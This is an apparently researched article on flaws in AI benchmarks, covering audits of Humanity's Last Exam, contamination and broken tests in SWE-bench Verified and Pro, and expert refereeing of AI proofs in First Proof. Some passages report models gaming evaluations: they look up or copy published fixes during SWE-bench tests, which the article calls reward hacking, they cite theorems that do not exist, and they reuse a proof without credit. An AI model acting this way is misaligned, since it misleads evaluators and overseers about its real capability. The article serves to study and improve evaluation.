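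In response to FutureHouse, the Humanity's Last Exam team also reviewed a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and found a disagreement rate of about 18%, compared with FutureHouse's 29%. When they counted a question as faulty if even one expert objected, their rate rose to 25%, which closed most of the gap and was almost within FutureHouse's margin of error.

The two sides disagree mainly about what should count as an error. The organisers argue that one reviewer is not enough, because in several cases another reviewer knew of a decades-old paper or a basic concept that settled the question. They add that some questions draw on the question writers' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may not confirm. Both points are reasonable, but question writers have a reason to defend their own work, and a process that seeks their agreement will tend to miss some real mistakes.

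The organisers also say that some multiple-choice questions require only the most plausible option. One example is a question about what adult snakeflies, a group of predatory insects, have been recorded eating. The answer key says nectar, but FutureHouse found no good source for this. The question writer mentions several papers in the explanation, but also notes that three of the other foods come from New Zealand, where no snakeflies live. A solver could therefore reach the expected answer by elimination, even if the evidence for nectar is weak. The question may be acceptable for an exam, but a correct answer is little evidence that a model knows about snakeflies.

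### HLE-Verified

The most thorough revision so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba. It reviews all 2,500 questions, including those where models' answers matched the key, which avoids the bias of an audit that starts from models' failures.

Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models then made eight attempts at the question, and the team compared their answers with the answer key. Alibaba's own experts accepted a question unchanged only if they found no errors in the question or answer and no serious ambiguity.

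For questions that looked repairable, two separate teams of specialists each proposed a correction, and models generated others. The in-house experts then chose or combined these, aiming to change as little as possible. They attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where they thought they could establish the right answer.

| Outcome | Questions | Share |
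|---|---|---|
| Accepted without changes | 668 | 27% |
| Repaired | 1,143 | 46% |
| Still uncertain | 689 | 28% |

More than 27% of the exam was sound, because the repaired group includes questions where only the worked solution, which graders never use, was faulty. The uncertain group also includes many humanities and engineering questions that the team could neither confirm nor reject.

The test results give a better estimate of how many questions had errors that affect scores. Zhai and colleagues ran the models on the text-only questions before and after the revision, and reported separate scores for the questions whose wording or answer they had corrected. Gemini 3 Pro gained 29.9 points on the corrected questions and 7.8 points overall. If its scores on the other questions stayed the same, the corrected questions make up 7.8/29.9, or 26%, of the total. Most of the other models' results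 imply almost exactly the same share. The last column below uses this share to calculate each model's score on the unchanged questions.

| Model | All, before | All, after | Corrected, before | Corrected, after | Unchanged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 40% |
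| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 24% |

The order of the models stayed the same, but the weaker models gained at least as many points as the stronger ones, whereas correcting FrontierMath should have widened the gaps between models. Grok 4.1 Fast solved 43% of the corrected questions and about 24% of the unchanged ones.

The filter could explain this. It removed sound questions that the models of 2024 answered correctly, but it kept questions with a wrong key even if the models could solve them, because their correct answers were marked wrong. Once someone corrects the key, many of those questions should be easy, and a weak model will gain a lot from them.

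The repairs may also have favoured models. The team used models' answers to find suspicious questions and suggest corrections, so some new keys may be answers that models tend to give, whether right or wrong. The 689 uncertain questions also remain in the unchanged group, where they probably lower every model's score. Zhai and colleagues could test the first explanation by running GPT-4o and o1 on the corrected questions. If those models now solve many of the questions they originally failed, the filter was at fault.

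One of the published repairs shows how much judgement the work involved. The question was about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose tokens that the main model accepts or rejects. Respondents had to say what fraction of proposals the main model would accept if the two models were identical. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips do the calculation slightly differently in the two roles. Alibaba's experts changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory. But the question describes a check that an engineer might run, and on real hardware the original answer could well be right.

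Wrong answer keys also make models look overconfident. The exam asks a model to state its confidence in each answer, and the calibration error measures how far that confidence is from the model's accuracy. Phan and colleagues found calibration errors above 70 points for all the early models, and took this to mean that models fail to recognise their limits. But a model that is confident and right will look badly calibrated if the key is wrong. On the questions Alibaba corrected, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 points. On the whole exam it fell only from 45 to 36, so some of the overconfidence was real.

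### Finding the answers during the test

Developers usually report two scores on this exam, one without tools and one with tools such as web search and code. Search creates a form of contamination that does not depend on training. The questions and many pages discussing them are public, so a model may come across the answer during the test.

In early 2025, the organisers looked for questions that a model could answer with a search engine but not without one, checked these by hand, and removed any that were easy to look up. This dealt with answers that were already on the web, but not with pages written about the exam since then.

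Stanford AIMS Lab, for instance, has a public page that lists test items one by one. The lab withholds the wording of the questions but shows the correct answers and the models' responses. One response repeats much of a question about which of six actors appeared together in television series. A model that searched for those actors' names could find this page and the answer, B, without having looked for the exam.

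Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam when it tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page of notes on that test. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the records of every run and flagged cases where Mythos Preview seemed to have retrieved an answer from a page about the exam. Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong. This review would catch a model that opened an obvious copy of the question, but a blocklist can only include pages that someone has found.

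Mythos Preview scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. As long as tools don't make the model worse at anything, answers that slipped past Anthropic's checks can have added at most the difference of 7.9 points. They probably added much less, because tools also help in legitimate ways, such as letting the model run a calculation or look up a paper the question relies on. A developer could measure the effect directly by running the same model with and without the blocklist. Running it with search on the private questions would be better still, since their answers should not be online.

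It is not always clear what should count as contamination. GPT-5.4 Pro used a 2011 preprint to skip much of the work on a FrontierMath problem, as a researcher would, and no one had leaked the answer. Research is harder to distinguish from contamination when a question on Humanity's Last Exam depends on one obscure fact, because finding the source is nearly the whole task.

### Scores up to late 2026

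Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. Progress was fast, but perhaps slightly slower than that. The best model in Alibaba's test, published in February 2026, scored 40% on the original questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro led Scale AI's leaderboard on 1 May 2026 with 46.4%, according to the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. The scores below come from the Nature paper for the first two models, from R&D World (2026) for the next four, and from Vellum, a software company that summarised Anthropic's figures, for the last three.

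| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | – |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |

Independent scores can be lower than the developers' own. Artificial Analysis measured 53% for Claude Fable 5, while Anthropic reported 57.8% without tools. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, says that Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Artificial Analysis's test because of its safeguards. These refusals probably explain little of the difference, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had set up the test so that Claude Opus 4.8 could answer in Fable's place, and Opus 4.8 scored only about seven points lower on the whole exam.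 If the gap on the refused questions was similar, the refusals lowered Fable's score by about 0.09 × 7 = 0.6 points, and most of the difference must come from the settings, the grader or the rest of the harness.

With tools, the five strongest models in the table score between 63.6% and 65.0%. The standard error of a score in this range is about one point, so the differences are too small to rank the models. Without tools, Fable 5.1 still scores visibly higher than Mythos Preview.

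### How high could a perfect solver score?

The answer depends on the share of questions that are faulty (*e*) and how often a model matches a faulty key (*g*). In Alibaba's test, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the original key on about 20% of the questions that the team later corrected. Some of those questions had correct keys and only faulty wording, so 20% probably overestimates *g* slightly. Substituting 20% for *g* in the formula for the attainable maximum, 1 − *e*(1 − *g*), gives the following range.

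| Estimate of faulty questions | Attainable maximum | Sound questions solved by Fable 5.1, with tools |
|---|---|---|
| 15%, from the organisers' audit | 88% | 73% |
| 26%, the share Alibaba corrected | 79% | 81% |
| 40%, if half of the uncertain questions are also faulty | 68% | 95% |

The estimates support very different conclusions about a score of 65%. If the organisers are right, Fable 5.1 still fails more than a quarter of the sound questions, and better models could gain over 20 points. In the last case, the exam is almost saturated. Scores with tools have stopped rising, which is consistent with that possibility and resembles the plateau on FrontierMath before the audit. But nearly all the recent scores are from one developer's models, so the halt may instead reflect weaknesses those models share.

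One test would be to run the newest models on the 668 questions that Alibaba's team accepted without changes. A score near 100% would suggest that errors in the questions or answer keys account for most of the points models lose on the full exam. It would not prove this, because the team may have been more willing to accept questions whose keys agreed with the models' answers.

The organisers announced an updated version, HLE-Rolling, to which they would keep adding questions and corrections. They intended it for use once models reach what the Nature paper calls the "noise ceiling" of the original. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists the original exam as a legacy test, along with GPQA Diamond, and its current index uses a test called HLE-Diamond instead.

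## SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro: grading by software tests

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark built from real software projects, grades bug fixes by running the projects' own tests, because a bug can usually be fixed in many ways, unlike a question on Humanity's Last Exam, which has one right answer. But programmers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so the tests sometimes reject a correct fix written differently. The original fixes are also on the public web, where a model can learn them in training or look them up during the evaluation.

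### From solved issue to task

Most open-source projects keep their code in public repositories on the website GitHub. A user who finds a bug describes it in a post called an issue. Someone then submits a repair, known as a pull request, usually with new tests to show that it works. SWE-bench contains 2,294 such issues from 12 Python projects.

In the grading procedure described in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the harness restores the project to its state just before the original repair and gives the model the text of the issue. The model works as an agent, meaning it can run commands and edit files on its own, but it does not see the tests. When the model finishes, the harness runs two sets of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the original repair is in place, so they check whether the bug is gone. The pass-to-pass tests pass both before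 and after the original repair, so they catch changes that break something else. The model's changes must pass every test in both sets.

Grading by tests works well when the tests check what the issue describes. In one task, a function in the algebra library SymPy crashed on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the new test checks that the function handles that expression, so any working repair passes. But in another, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn noticed that a function ignored one of its settings and asked why. The maintainers decided to retire the setting, and the test requires the exact wording of a warning they agreed on later. A model that sees only the user's question has almost no chance of producing that wording.

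### How annotators chose the 500 Verified tasks

In 2024 OpenAI worked with 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was and on how likely the tests were to reject a valid repair. OpenAI removed any task that received a 2 or higher on either scale from any of the three. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in all. About 540 tasks remained, and SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of them.

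The annotators also estimated how long each repair would take a developer, assuming the developer could work out the solution. They put 196 of the 500 tasks at under 15 minutes and only 45 at over an hour, although OpenAI had kept as many of the longer tasks as it could. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, later counted 161 of these tasks that needed a change of only one or two lines.

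GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the Verified tasks, compared with 16% of the original set. Some of the difference came from Verified's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening had removed impossible tasks from every difficulty level.

### The audit of February 2026

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked the faults they found. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

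| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, has the most common fault. Pylint includes a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a piece of software. A user filed an issue asking for the diagrams to show the types that programmers declare in their code, so that a value declared as text would appear as text. The programmer who made the change put part of the work into a new function called `get_annotation`. The tests import that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. If a model solves the problem without creating a function called `get_annotation`, the tests stop with an import error before they check any diagrams.

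In one SymPy task, the tests cover more than the task description does. The original pull request fixed three separate issues with the same function, and its tests check all three repairs, but the description contains only one of the issues. OpenAI's models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. If no model could pass them fairly, the highest fair score was 418 out of 500, or about 84%, and the best model was only 13 or 14 tasks below that.

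The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 tasks from those o3 didn't regularly pass, which concentrates faulty tasks as the filter on Humanity's Last Exam did. Overly strict tests are presumably much rarer among the other 362 tasks, since o3 regularly passed those. The 16.4% is better read as a minimum, because o3 may have passed some unfair tests by remembering the right names, and tests that accept incomplete fixes would mostly belong to tasks it solved.

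In April 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a score of 93.9%, averaged over five runs, which is above the supposed ceiling of 84%. Even if the model solved all 418 of the other tasks, it must also have passed about 51 of the 82 faulty ones, or more than 60%. Some of those tasks were evidently easier to pass than the engineers thought, perhaps because a capable model can guess what a maintainer would call a function. Another possible explanation is that the model remembered the solutions from its training data.

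### What models remembered

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that Django had added this option in about version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the original fix and the tests. It had 15 turns to try different approaches, and it could supply the opening words of the other model's reply. A separate model judged how much new detail each reply contained, and for the worst cases OpenAI checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

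The published example from Gemini is the most convincing. GPT-5 gave it only the task's identification number, and Gemini produced the task's description and the repair, down to the line numbers. GPT-5.2 had the number and part of the issue's title, and supplied the new line of code. OpenAI calls this the exact repair, but the model put the line too early in the function, where it would have rejected some valid logins. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted four lines of code and the comment above them. The repair deleted those lines, so they were already in the project's public code, and any agent working on the task would see them. The quotation shows that Opus had seen the project, but it is weaker evidence that Opus had learned the solution.

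These examples show that the models had seen at least some of the material in training, but not how much this raised their scores, because a model may remember a fix it could have worked out anyway. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve tasks they had seen, but it published only a few examples and no estimate of the effect on scores.

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect by disguising the projects. They reworded the issues, reordered the code, rewrote the part near the bug and renamed the project's files and functions, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. The program behaved as before. All four models they tested did worse on the disguised version.

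| Model | Original | Disguised | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |

The Gemini model's result is not comparable with the others, because the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Renaming caused most of the drop in scores, and rewording the issue had little effect. But a name like `LedgerSuite` is also less helpful than `QuerySet`, even to a programmer who has never seen Django.

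To address that objection, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise reduced GPT-5.4-mini's successes by about a quarter, and the same reduction here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The loss on the older tasks probably reflects general familiarity with famous projects as well as memory of particular repairs.

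Anthropic had a model compare every submitted repair with the original and flag suspicious resemblances, such as identical comments. The flagged tasks made up 8 to 15% of each SWE-bench version examined, and removing them narrowed Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The full lead on Verified was 13 points, so copied repairs cannot account for most of it. However, this check would miss a model that remembers only where the bug is, and comparing two Anthropic models gives little evidence of how much memory raised both models' scores.

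### What SWE-bench Pro changed

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI had released in September 2025. Deng and colleagues built SWE-bench Pro from 1,865 tasks in 41 projects and divided the tasks into three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Projects | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Open |
| Held out | 858 | 12 | Private, for checking against the public set |
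| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Private code bought from startups |

The projects in the public and held-out sets have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to deter companies from training on the code. The licences are only a legal obstacle, so a crawler can still copy the files. In its questioning, OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, but much less than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair.

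To make the tests fair, people rewrote each description and added a list of requirements covering what the tests check. Where necessary, they also named the functions that the tests call, which would have fixed the Pylint task. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, in runs limited to 50 steps and $2 per task. Deng and colleagues attribute the lower score to tests rejecting valid solutions. The requirements probably also make the work easier, because they specify what to build.

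SWE-bench Pro's tasks are also larger. Deng and colleagues excluded tiny edits, and the average repair changes 107 lines in four files. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest initial score, 43.6%.

### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

The new descriptions did not solve the problem. In May 2026 Datacurve published a comparison of SWE-bench Pro with its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on every task, and had a language model judge whether each repair worked. The tests in SWE-bench Pro accepted 8.5% of the wrong repairs and rejected 24% of the correct ones. The figures for DeepSWE were 0.3% and 1.1%.

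Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, and 30 tasks is a small sample. Errors cluster in particular tasks, so the uncertainty on the 24% is probably around eight percentage points either way, before allowing for mistakes by the judge. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the scores. If the tests rejected 24% of all correct repairs, a perfect programmer would score 76%, yet Mythos Preview had already reached 77.8% in April. Part of the explanation may be that a model that has memorized the original repair would pass the strict tests.

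OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit published in July, supports the general finding. An automatic filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), with a researcher making the final decision. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

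The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a broken task whose description called for one space while the hidden test required two. But some of the faults OpenAI counted make a task too easy. The engineers said the main problem was tests that miss much of the requested feature in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents said so in 4.1%. Subtracting 30% from 100% therefore doesn't give the maximum attainable score, though a similar subtraction roughly does for FrontierMath.

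### Looking up the repair

An agent with access to the web or the project's later history may find the fix during the test. Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the published fix in 63% of its successful runs on SWE-bench Pro, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an article from the coding-tool company Cursor.

The share of undeserved successes may be lower than 63%, because a model that copies a repair can sometimes solve the task without it. In another test, reported in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a leading model copied the original repair from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still solved 237 of these. Copying had therefore added 114 tasks, or about 16 points on the public set, to its score. That is a large error, but only a third of the 351 copied tasks.

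Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index in June for this reason. GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Opus 4.8. It had scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and 64 to 84 on the index's other tests. Rewarding models for looking up the answer can evidently change their ranking, which the wrong answer keys in FrontierMath hardly did.

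### The repaired version and its scores

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues from Scale AI and Reflection AI released a corrected public set. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks that AI reviewers had flagged, and a final review covered the rest.

| Main fault | Repaired | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests check something the description doesn't state | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
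| Description gives away the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading setup | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

In all, they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%. This is far higher than OpenAI's 30%, partly because about half of the 480 had problems only in the grading setup, such as a script that ran a project's entire test suite and sometimes ran out of memory. The first four rows of the table add up to 212 tasks, or 29%.

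The engineers added the missing information to the description and never changed a test to fit it. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task, then wrote a solution from the new description alone, and the repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. In one task, about a program that lists the applications on a Mac, the description led models to report an application as "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No model configuration had solved this task before the correction, and all five systems tried afterwards solved it.

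The new harness blocks web access during the test and grades each repair in a fresh copy of the project, so an agent cannot get credit for tampering with the machine it worked on. Under these conditions, the strongest models solve almost all the tasks. The last column gives scores on 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed.

| Model | All 642 tasks | 51 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
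| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87.2% | 52.9% |

Opus 5 failed four tasks, but at least one leading model solved each of the 642, so no test is impossible to pass. The benchmark is saturated for the leading models, with Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra only four apart even on the hard tasks, but it still separates cheaper models. The harness matters less than it once did. In 2024, GPT-4's score on an easy subset of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the harness. When Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses each, two models' scores moved by less than two points and the third's by 7.5.

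Scores this high could be inflated by the opposite fault, tests that are too easy to pass. The engineers wrote almost no new tests, so they could deal with a lenient one only by removing the task. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an independent check of 100 tasks from the corrected set, 23 of which still accepted a wrong repair. The same check found 9 such tasks among 112 in a later version of DeepSWE. The researchers were looking for wrong repairs that would pass, and an ordinary run may never produce one, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of Opus 5's successes are false. But passing one of those tasks is weaker evidence of a correct repair than it appears.

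The corrections cannot remove contamination from training either, because the public repairs are older than the models. Scale AI could use its 858 held-out tasks to estimate how much this contamination affects scores.

### Which coding benchmarks developers report

No single successor has replaced SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI no longer reports it, but Anthropic still did in April 2026, along with Pro and two other variants. Mythos Preview scored 87.3% on the variant covering nine programming languages and 59% on the one that adds screenshots and design sketches. The Center for AI Safety adopted Pro for its public dashboard and runs every model in the same setup, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

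Many developers also report Terminal-Bench, in which an agent carries out varied tasks by typing commands. Its results depend heavily on time limits. Mythos Preview scored 82% under the standard rules, and 92.1% after Anthropic applied the maintainers' latest corrections and allowed four hours per task.

Some companies have built their own benchmarks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) leads with results on CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, and also reports Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Multilingual. DeepSWE's 113 tasks are new work for real projects, so no published fix existed for a model to learn. Epoch AI notes that DeepSWE's handwritten tests check what the program does without requiring a particular implementation.

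Passing the tests is also a lower standard than programmers apply to one another's code. *Introducing FrontierCode*, by Cognition, another maker of coding agents, cites experiments by the evaluation group METR in which high-scoring models often wrote fixes that a project's maintainers would have rejected. FrontierCode therefore also grades code quality. When it was introduced, the best open-source model, Kimi K2.6, scored 3.8% on the hardest part.

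## First Proof: mathematicians referee AI proofs

First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems write complete proofs and specialists grade them. A complete proof leaves less room for guessing than the final answers that FrontierMath checks, but there is no answer key, so somebody has to read it. Eleven mathematicians launched the project in February 2026 with ten questions, and new batches of ten followed in June and October.

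### Questions with unpublished answers

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) drew the first batch of questions from their own research. They had already answered each one with a proof of about five pages that had never appeared online or in a talk. They posted the questions with encrypted answers and released the answers about a week later.

This design guarantees that every question has an answer and a fairly short proof, so a failure can't be due to an impossible question. It also keeps the answers out of the training data, so the organisers could let models search the web freely.

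The page limit excludes most important theorems. Many of the questions are lemmas, or steps in a longer argument, and would not merit their own paper. Mathematicians had also already chosen the questions and the concepts for stating them, which Abouzaid and colleagues consider a large part of research. A typical mathematician might produce only a few suitable questions a year, and each batch can be used only once because the organisers publish it. Epoch AI can run every new model on the same private FrontierMath problems, but First Proof needs new questions for each batch.

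Choosing the questions also put their secrecy at some risk, because the organisers tested about 20 candidates on commercial models, whose owners keep conversations for days or weeks. For the second batch they used a service with no data retention. No model solved any of the ten questions they kept, but they dropped only two candidates at this stage, both because the answer followed quickly from published work. This selection was much milder than the filter for Humanity's Last Exam.

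### The first batch and its disputed claims

The first batch was an open trial. Anyone could use any system with any amount of human help, and mathematicians discussed the results on a message board without formally grading them.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten questions. Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems*, reports that the company first claimed six probable solutions, then withdrew its proof for Problem 2, a question about integrals in number theory, after seeing the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) lists the five proofs it still considered likely correct, for Problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. OpenAI staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a promising strategy or asked it to expand a proof after experts commented, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts.

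Google tested two versions of an agent called Aletheia without help. Both versions returned nothing for four of the problems. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) counts six solutions, for Problems 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10, using the better of the two proofs for each. If both companies' final lists are right, together they solved eight different problems.

In *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI*, Moskowitz gives a more cautious total of at least six for all the systems together. The organisers found some of the proofs nearly impossible to check and often could not tell how much of the work a person had done.

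### How the verdict on one proof changed

The experts' verdict on Aletheia's proof for Problem 8 became less favourable, although nobody found an error in it. The problem is about surfaces made of flat polygons in four-dimensional space, with four polygons meeting at every corner. Each polygon is Lagrangian, meaning that a kind of signed area from the geometry of classical mechanics is zero on it. The question is whether one can always smooth the corners and edges while keeping the surface Lagrangian.

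Aletheia's proof smooths the surface near each corner and then extends the smoothing along the edges. Three outside specialists read it before the deadline, and all three judged it correct. A mathematician at Google had reservations, so the team asked for more opinions. In the end, five of seven experts called the proof correct, while one specialist and one mathematician from a neighbouring field called it incomplete. The weakest part was the extension along the edges, which the proof only sketched.

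Feng and colleagues found that all seven experts essentially agreed about the mathematics. The experts disagreed about whether the missing detail was minor, which mattered because Google had defined "correct" as publishable after minor revisions. If Google had collected only the first three opinions, it would have reported a unanimous verdict.

### The second batch: rules and grades

The organisers set stricter rules for the second batch, which *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes in full. They ran the tests themselves and accepted only systems built on publicly available models. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt at the ten questions, whose human proofs now ran to as many as eight pages.

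Four systems produced 39 proofs. The organisers replaced the systems' names with animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, and gave each proof to two or three referees, who used four grades. There were thirty referees, three for each problem, and they did most of the reading at a two-day meeting at Harvard.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any remaining objections are about style |
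| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct |
| Major revisions | A flaw that would take significant work to repair |
| Reject | No clear way to rescue the approach |

The first two grades counted as a pass. Referees separated minor from major revisions by asking whether they would trust a specialist to fix the gap without anyone checking the fix. Google's reviewers had no such rule for Problem 8. Referees also commented on novelty, exposition and citations, but they could not grade a comprehensible, correct proof below "minor revisions", however badly it was written or referenced.

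An editorial board then settled on one verdict for each proof. The counts below come from those verdicts.

| System | Flawless | Minor | Major | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

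Seventeen of the 39 proofs passed, and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing proof. ProofCouncil did best, with six passes. It produced nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors, and the organisers thought it would plausibly have solved it. Technical faults also corrupted Momus's run.

A harness built around a model did not always help. Moonshot was built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and solved the same five problems as that model alone, at about 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil used mainly the same model and solved two problems that the model alone had failed.

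### What the referees found in the proofs

Many of the proofs covered routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest one. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 4 deduced the result in a few lines from a theorem it attributed to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth, but that paper contains no such theorem. On Problem 5, the same model's answer cited a real result but misstated it as holding everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (any exceptions have total probability zero). This error invalidated the proof, and the referees thought a non-expert would have trouble spotting it.

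Problem 3 would have been especially hard to grade with an answer key. Suppose several coins each land heads with probability *p*, and each is assigned a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The total weight of the coins that land heads is *p* on average. The task is to find the values of *p* for which the chance that this total is *p* or more is always at least *p*.

The property fails for *p* = 0.4. With three coins of weight 1/3, at least two must land heads for the total to reach 0.4, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is below 0.4. Mathematicians suspect the property holds for every *p* up to 1/3, but the people who posed the problem had proved it only for values up to 10⁻⁴⁶, apart from some special cases.

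ProofCouncil ruled out every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2, and proved the property for two families of fractions, one of them apparently new. It missed the authors' main result, but all three referees asked only for minor revisions. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed to settle the whole range, but its proof was wrong. Its referees rejected it because it depended on two statements that the cited papers do not contain, one of which is close to an open conjecture. A grader who rewarded the more complete answer would have preferred this proof to ProofCouncil's.

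Citations were poor even in correct work. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz, who had also set the problem. Two of them didn't cite his paper, although they reused his labels for the points in the argument. The referees noted that a human author would have been accused of plagiarism.

The time people had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether models could solve it.

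| Problem | Time the authors needed | Systems that passed |
|---|---|---|
| 7, combinatorial topology | Three to four hours | 4 of 4 |
| 1, computability | Several days | 3 of 4 |
| 4, metric geometry | About two weeks, part-time | 0 of 4 |
| 5, random differential equations | Four to five weeks | 1 of 4 |
| 6, lattice theory | Four to five months | 2 of 3 |

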